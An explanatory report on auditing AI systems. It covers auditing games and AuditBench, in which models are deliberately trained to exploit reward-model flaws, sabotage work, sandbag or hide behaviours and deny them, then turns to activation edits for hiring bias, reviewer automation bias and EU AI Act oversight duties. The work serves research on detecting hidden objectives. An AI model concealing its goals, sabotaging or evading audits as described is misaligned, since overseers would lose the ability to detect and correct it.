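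It is hard to know whether such a search works, because an auditor who reports no fault may have examined a sound model or missed the fault. Researchers address this with an auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group, which does not know what the fault is, tries to find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had four human teams search a language model for an objective the researchers had planted in it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing some 50 of these flaws, such as higher scores for replies that recommend a film or give numbers needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might notice that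 an explanation of photosynthesis ended with a list of documentaries, but to find the objective, the auditor had to realise that this and dozens of other oddities had a single cause.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the model's concealed objective. People can evidently find such objectives, but four teams and one model are weak evidence about how much each kind of access contributed.

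Later work on the same fault shows that black-box audits can miss an objective the model has been trained to conceal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and tried two black-box techniques from the original game. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other makes it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original game, 1.2% of samples from the first technique and 11.4% from the second revealed something about the flaws. In the replication, both techniques revealed almost nothing once the model had been trained to conceal its objective.

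The researchers then found a pattern of activity inside the model that appeared whenever it exploited a flaw, whether by recommending a film or adding a decimal place. However, they knew what they were looking for and are unsure whether the pattern would have helped a team that did not. In the unaltered Llama model, the same pattern appears mostly with technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it.

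A game at the UK AI Security Institute was harder for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that black-box checks could not reliably identify models that hid their abilities. Measurements of internal activity did better but also raised false alarms.

### Investigator agents

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic replaced them with investigator agents, which are language models given tools and instructed to find out how another model misbehaves. Researchers can run an agent on the same game repeatedly, starting fresh each time, to measure how often it succeeds and which tools help.

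A single agent found the planted objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Success depended on tools for reading the model's internal activity and on a search engine for its training data, neither of which a black-box auditor has. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

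Anthropic built two other agents. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

An audit's outcome can depend on whether a person reads the test results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who read its reports and the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's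 own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its summary left them out. They also barely moved the averages, because many other conversations showed milder misbehaviour. The harmless versions behaved worse than released Claude models, which made the task harder than usual. Still, anyone who commissions an automated audit should ask for the worst transcripts as well as the scores.

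### AuditBench

Researchers need more than a handful of planted faults to compare auditing tools fairly. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and one gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

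Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They report that, when questioned before further training, document-trained models confessed to the behaviour in about 51% of tests and conversation-trained models in about 9%. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method showed the models only replies that kept the behaviour hidden. The stricter method, called KTO, also showed them confessions as examples to avoid, and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession produced 56 models.

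The investigator agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, because an audit report with one correct finding and nine false ones would be of limited use to a bank. The agent ran 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations.

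| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | Writes the first words of the model's reply, makes it write the user's message, or makes it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies 50 transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Another model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the technique | 51.6% |
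| Scaffolded user sampling | The same, for user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The same, for text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | Pushes internal activity towards a pattern linked with honest answers | 22.3% |

Four more white-box tools fell short of the scaffolded ones. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, were among the best of them, as was a form of steering based on prefilled confessions. Sparse autoencoders, which break the activity down into thousands of labelled features, helped little. The logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict partway through its computation, also helped little.

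How the researchers had trained the target mattered as much as the tool:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average, compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Milder | About the same | Modest gain over chat alone |
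| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then by the stricter method. A company that tested its auditing software only on document-trained models would greatly overestimate how well the software works.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

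Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without an agent and found that tools that revealed useful evidence often did not raise the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem is that the agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The scaffolded versions sent many varied prompts at once, which removed the need for good judgement here.

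Noisy tools also misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. Agents with the Petri transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would normally have found by chatting with it.

Even good evidence needs interpretation. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A more capable agent might do better, so the gap may narrow as models improve.

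### Black-box tools and white-box access

In AuditBench, the agent failed in almost two thirds of runs when it could only chat with the model, which suggests that outside auditors need more than a chat window. The best black-box tools required control over the format of the model's input, which ordinary chat products do not give their users. An auditor of the bank's assistant would have to negotiate for that control.

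The comparison also favoured black-box tools because the scaffolded ones could send new prompts on any subject the agent suggested, whereas the tools that read internal activity used 50 fixed, general prompts. A behaviour that appears only when the user works for Anthropic may leave little trace in the activity those prompts produce. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find that behaviour, but with scaffolded user sampling it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Another model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

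However, auditors with white-box access may be able to search the training data or train the model, as well as read its internal activity. The agents in Anthropic's 2025 study relied on searching the training data, which AuditBench did not test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of extra training on a fixed dataset can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor does not know what triggers them, although nobody has yet compared the method with others. The evidence supports starting with varied black-box prompts, which worked best and take few resources, then asking for deeper access to test suspicions that prompting cannot settle.

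### Planted faults and natural ones

All these success rates are for faults that researchers planted deliberately. Intensive training on one odd behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, which would make the auditor's task easier than it is in practice.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. White-box tools still found the quirks far more easily in some models than in others. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had included them in the model's original training, which is probably closest to how natural faults arise. They were also hard to find in models that had learned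 them from another model's replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% on directly trained ones. The tools generally worked best when they could compare the model with an earlier version without the quirk, which an auditor may not have.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of a small Llama model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment in young patients or low doses in Asian patients. An investigator agent saw ten biased answers from each of 163 models and then questioned the model. It identified the racial bias most reliably and the age bias least reliably. White-box tools helped it identify the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at identifying the age bias. Without white-box tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning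 openly used the bias (correlation 0.79). This dependence is worrying because written reasoning often omits such influences, as Arcuschin and colleagues found in their loan experiments.

The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent read a model's replies to real users, picked out something unexpected and edited the prompt until it found what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return in 26 of 30 replies. The program's parameters were called "max" and "min", although "max" was not the highest number it could return. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars.

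The researchers then asked another agent to predict the effects of these edits, giving it one of three white-box tools, all of which had been useful on planted faults. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. Their output usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but in one sample it described the detail as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The researchers excluded tools that alter the model, because altering it could come close to running the experiment itself. The negative result therefore applies to reading a model's internals and leaves open how useful it is to change them.

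The prompt-editing method is attractive for an auditor of the bank's system because it combines an open search with a test. An agent could go through thousands of past recommendations, pick out strange ones, and change one detail of their prompts at a time to see what caused them.

### An activation edit worked by hand

White-box access makes it possible to change a concept inside the model instead of in the text. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space of numbers. An activation edit changes how far an activation extends in one such direction:

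h' = h − (h·v − c)v

Here h is the original activation, h' is the edited one, v is a list of numbers of length one that gives the concept's direction, and c is the concept's neutral value. The product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Take h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and c = 1:

1. The extent along v is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.
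2. This exceeds the neutral value by 3 − 1 = 2.
3. The edit subtracts 2 × (1, 0) from (3, 4), which gives (1, 4).

Suppose v represents race, and (3, 4) comes from a résumé with a White-sounding name. The same résumé with a Black-sounding name might give (−1, 4). The edit sets the first number to the neutral value of 1, halfway between 3 and −1, so both activations become (1, 4) and later layers receive the same information for both candidates. The second number, which might represent work experience, does not change.

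### Hiring decisions before and after the edit

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this edit to hiring. They first tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on real information technology résumés, changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

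With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates grew to as much as 12 percentage points, and in Mistral Small 24B it rose from 2 to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested also favoured Black candidates over White ones.

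The effects of the prompt were hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta's culture, three of the commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models gave reasons first, and returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. An employer that tested only the simple prompt would not have found these effects.

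Karvonen and Marks needed the models' weights for the edit, so they used four open models. To find each direction, they took the average activation for texts about one group, subtracted the average for the other, and rescaled the result. They set the neutral value halfway between the two groups. They then applied the edit at every layer and every position in the text, for race and gender together. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. A cruder edit that set the value to zero made some Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

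The edit also had side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of candidates each model accepted under the realistic prompt:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
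| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias. For Gemma 3 12B, removing bias cannot explain the whole change. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points and both move to a rate between their original ones, the overall rate changes by at most 6 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size could add up to 6 more. The model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit apparently also made it more likely to accept candidates in general.

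### Testing a cause

An auditor can use an activation edit to find out why a system treats two groups differently. Karvonen and Marks did this with résumés that contained no names but mentioned an alumni group, either from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. The colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, so this result alone did not show that the models were responding to race. But an edit based on a direction representing race in the models' activations, which the researchers had derived from entirely different texts, removed most of the gap, so the models had probably inferred race from the college.

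The inference holds only if the direction represents the intended trait and not something else. Karvonen and Marks derived theirs from prompts that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, and Christian and Mazor later found that many prompts from that study differed in more than race. If the prompts used for the edit had the same defect, the direction may represent other things too. An auditor can partly check this by making edits of the same size in random directions. If those change as many decisions, the result is not evidence about race. An edit that changes no decisions doesn't show that the trait has no effect, because the model may represent the trait in some other way.

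For the baker's loan, changing the words "self-employed" in the application is simpler and easier to interpret than editing the model's activations. Self-employment and irregular income often occur together, so their directions inside the model may overlap, and an edit meant to remove one could also remove some of the other. Activation edits are more useful when a trait shows in many small clues, such as clubs, colleges and turns of phrase, that an auditor could not reliably remove from the text. If the bank rents its model from a provider that keeps the weights private, only the provider can make such an edit.

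### Auditing a repaired model

A company can also leave the edit switched on as a repair, but this requires different evidence. An edit that tests a cause only has to change the decisions in question while the experiment runs, whereas a repair affects every later decision, including many the auditor never examined.

The repaired system therefore needs a new audit, because the findings about the old one no longer describe it. An employer that applied the edit to Gemma 3 12B would see a much smaller racial gap, but the model would also accept a quarter more candidates and score lower on general knowledge. The new audit should repeat the paired tests with the employer's own prompts and with résumés that weren't used to design the repair. It should also check whether the system still selects suitable people, since a model that accepted everyone would also have no gap.

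Testing after a repair should also cover traits that the repair did not target. Karvonen and Marks examined only race, limited to Black and White candidates, and gender, limited to men and women. They did not measure whether the edit changed the treatment of older or disabled applicants. A hospital also cannot assume that an edit that works for hiring is safe for triage. A patient's sex can be medically relevant, and a model that cannot use it may give worse advice about a possible pregnancy.

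The company should also record the repair in the audit trail, with its own version number and approval. Sheshadri and colleagues computed their steering directions separately for each of the 56 models, because the same texts produce different activations in models with different weights. If the provider updates the model, the company has to derive the directions again and repeat the tests.

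## Testing whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

No test or repair removes every fault, so many organisations have a person confirm what the system recommends. The loan officer who confirmed the baker's refusal was meant to be such a safeguard. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into questions for an auditor, such as whether overseers can adjust a ranking of applicants. The answers describe what reviewers are able to do, but the auditor has to test reviewers to find out how often they catch an error.

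### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation.

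*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that the bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission. A clinician makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong drug because an assistant suggested it, and an error of omission by forgetting a follow-up appointment because the assistant's draft left it out.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5%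 among very experienced ones.

### Physicians who received faulty diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The trial involved 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

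| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 |
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, reasoning scores differed by an average of 14.0 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the physicians who relied on faulty advice did so by choice.

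The trial had no group that worked without AI. In three cases, the physicians given faulty advice also did not get the correct advice that the others received, so part of the difference may be lost help rather than harm. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its baseline.

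How well the result applies to ordinary practice is also uncertain. The patients were fictitious, and a physician with a real patient could ask another question or order a test, which might expose more errors. But half of the recommendations in the faulty group were wrong. Errors are presumably rarer in a working system, which may make reviewers less watchful.

### Reviews that worked better

A later trial tested a way to make reviewers more alert. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, including three recommendations that were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average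 of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit could therefore be small or substantial, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. A hospital that adopted the traffic light would also need to test it on errors that all three models miss, because a green light could make the reviewer more confident in those wrong answers.

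Human checking can also remove most errors from a draft. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into notes, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may do less well with a language model's drafts, because the model's mistakes tend to read smoothly, whereas a misheard word often looks odd. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to notice.

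An organisation may still overestimate what its reviewers contribute if it compares their decisions only with those of people working without the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses, whether it served as a first or a second opinion. But the physicians and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone. To find out what review adds, an auditor has to compare the final decisions with the model's recommendations.

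### Why an override rate says little

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. The reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturn 3% of the others:

1. They correct 0.40 × 80 = 32 errors, which leaves 48.
2. They overturn 0.03 × 920 ≈ 28 correct recommendations.
3. The final decisions contain 48 + 28 = 76 errors.

Without any review there would have been 80, so the reviewers have barely helped. They changed about 60 recommendations, an override rate of 6%, which a manager might take as a sign of active oversight. But reviewers with very different abilities could produce the same rate:

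| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturn only wrong recommendations | 60 | 0 | 6% | 20 |
| The reviewers in the example | 32 | 28 | 6% | 76 |
| Overturn recommendations at random | 5 | 55 | 6% | 130 |

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its outputs. When a model improves, reviewers who used to reduce the total number of errors can start to increase it. If the model made only 50 errors, the same reviewers would correct 20 and add 28 or 29.

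These totals count every error equally, which is often wrong. If the 32 corrected errors were dangerous prescriptions and the 28 new ones were unnecessary phone calls to patients, the review was well worth doing. An auditor should grade errors by their consequences before adding them up.

### Seeding known errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows which of the model's recommendations are wrong, so an auditor cannot use the records to calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch. A seeded-error test solves this by placing cases with known errors among the reviewers' usual ones.

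Biro and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians dealt inadequately with the errors, and that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, so an auditor who only interviewed them would have got a much more favourable picture.

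The seeded errors should resemble the ones the system makes. For the hospital's note-writing assistant, the auditor could change "no chest pain" to "chest pain" in some notes and delete the follow-up appointment from others. The auditor should report a separate catch rate for each type of error, since reviewers may be much better at spotting false statements than omissions.

The test also needs correct cases, to measure how often reviewers overturn good recommendations. If too many cases are wrong, the reviewers may guess they are being tested and become unusually careful. The auditor must stop seeded cases before they affect a real patient or customer, and should mark them in the audit trail so that nobody mistakes them for real approvals.

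A small test gives only a rough estimate. The bank's loan officers overturned 6 of 50 seeded errors, or 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 24%. This is enough to conclude that the officers miss most errors, but a test of this size could not tell whether a training course had raised the catch rate from 12% to 20%.

### Judging cases before the advice appears

A seeded-error test does not show why a reviewer missed an error. The reviewer may have lacked the knowledge to recognise it, or may have been able to decide correctly without the system's recommendation. To find out, the auditor can ask reviewers to record their own decision, then show them the system's advice and let them change their decision.

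In a hypothetical test, officers judge 200 old loan files for which senior underwriters have agreed on the right answer. The system's recommendation is wrong in 40 of them. The officers decide 30 of those 40 correctly before seeing the recommendation, but switch to the wrong answer in 12 after seeing it. Those 12 switches are automation bias. The officers may need better training to handle the ten files they got wrong from the start.

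The advice may also have helped. On the 160 files where the recommendation is correct, the officers get 128 right on their own and 152 after seeing it. Across all 200 files, they get 158 right without the system and 170 with it, while the system alone gets 160 right. The bank could reasonably keep both the system and the officers, and concentrate on the 12 switches.

In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. A test in which the officers decide first may therefore make them look more independent than they are in daily work. The auditor can check this by giving a randomly chosen group of officers the same files with the recommendation shown first, as usual.

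If deciding first improves the results, the bank could adopt it permanently, but its staff may resist. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but users rated them worse than less demanding interfaces.

### Time spent and use of drafts

Activity logs are easier to collect than test results and cover every case. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used logs from a New York health system to study 75 health professionals, who used 19.4% of the messages AI drafted for them. This low figure shows that they did not accept the drafts wholesale, but not whether they rejected the right ones.

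Review time is most informative when it is too short for the reviewer to have read the file. The loan officer confirmed the baker's refusal after 50 seconds. If officers who judge similar files without a recommendation need six minutes to read the accounts, she probably did not read them, and a log of the documents she opened could confirm this. The bank's target of 60 files an hour would then be a more likely cause than her character. A long review time is weaker evidence that the officer read the file, because she may have left it open while answering the phone.

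### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The system may not be a language model, but its safety also depends on human review. The pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments.

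*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, *Becker's Hospital Review*) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), however, quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, and that the final sample is 10% a month. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

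Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

If 3% of prescriptions contained an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be just below 5%. An error-free sample of that size therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. A common shortcut for error-free samples is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% for 500 prescriptions. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If a treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no reactions among the first 100 patients.

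The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only 40%, as in the earlier example, finding none in 100 prescriptions leaves an upper bound of about 7.4% on the error rate. Two physicians reviewing separately would catch more errors, but if both see the system's choice first and defer to it, the gain would be smaller than that calculated for independent reviewers.

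Agreement with physicians is an awkward safety target for the same reason: reviewers who defer to the system help it pass. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, shows how agreement figures can mislead. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When they asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal. The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only cases where the first physician had not agreed.

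However, the physicians called 31% of the system's refusals to renew "overly cautious". The state has also started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes analyses that grade disagreements by medical risk, which is more useful than a percentage alone.

In the last stage of the acne pilot, most prescriptions receive no routine review. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. If reviewers caught only 40% of the errors they saw, the chance of missing all ten would rise to about 66%. The company also promises to review every case involving a side effect or an escalation, which would catch some of the missed errors after the patient has used the treatment.

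A seeded-error test would show how far the physicians' agreement with the system can be trusted. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) already allows outside auditors vetted by the state to receive de-identified data. These auditors could add invented patients to the physicians' queue, including some with severe acne, which the pilot excludes, and count how many of the system's prescriptions the physicians reject.

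## The EU AI Act's rules on logs, oversight and conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act sets general rules for whole classes of AI systems, whereas Utah set the terms of its acne pilot in an agreement with one company. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places its most extensive duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The EU postponed most of those duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

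Suppose a software company builds a system on another developer's language model to score loan applicants, and sells it to the baker's bank. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

### What makes the system high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under eight points. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place loan scoring under point 5(b), which covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes an exception for detecting fraud. Another law firm, William Fry, reads the guidelines as classifying a credit-scoring system as high-risk whatever other functions it has. On that reading, the software company could not avoid the rules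 by selling its scorer as part of a general office assistant.

The baker is self-employed and applies in her own name, so her application falls under point 5(b), which would not cover a system that scored only limited companies. Some providers can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but Article 6(3) does not allow this for systems that profile people, as a credit-scoring system does.

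If the bank had commissioned the system and used it under its own name, the bank would be both provider and deployer. In the example, the software company depends on the model's developer for information. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will supply.

A different rule applies when a company turns someone else's finished product, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original provider to share its documentation and the product's known failure modes, and to allow access for testing. This duty addresses a weakness of the three-layered approach, which relied on companies to pass on what they knew. But the original provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into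 a high-risk system.

### Duties that produce evidence

| Duty | Who is responsible | What an auditor could ask for in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Foreseeable harms, such as unfair refusals, and the measures against them |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | How the system works, how the company tested it, and with what results |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider builds the logging; both keep logs | Records of the system's operation |
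| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it; deployer assigns people | Instructions, and the loan officers' training and authority |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Written procedures for development, testing and incidents |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | The monitoring plan and what it has found |
| Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) | Deployer, for credit scoring and some other uses | Who could be harmed by the bank's use, and what it will do about it |

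The technical documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, be clear enough for an authority to check, and include the monitoring plan. The EU had intended to require a standard template for that plan, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

These duties give an auditor criteria but few thresholds. For example, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data but sets no numerical limit on the difference between two groups' refusal rates. The software company has to choose a limit and justify it.

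Under the amendment, the company may look for bias using sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity, only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It would therefore normally start with invented applications, as in a paired test, and would have to record why these were not enough before using real applicants' ethnicity. The bank may use such data under the same conditions.

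Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives the basic rule that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take, as *Article 14 human oversight* sets out. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five things the measures must enable overseers to do, including understanding the system's limitations, staying aware of automation bias and overriding an output. The deployer must ensure its overseers have the competence, training and authority for the job.

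IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies would offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, what should prompt an intervention and where difficult cases go. The bank could record all of this and its officers could still miss most errors, because Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

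### What Article 12 requires in a log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

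Only one kind of system has a list of minimum contents. Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Their logs must include:

- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

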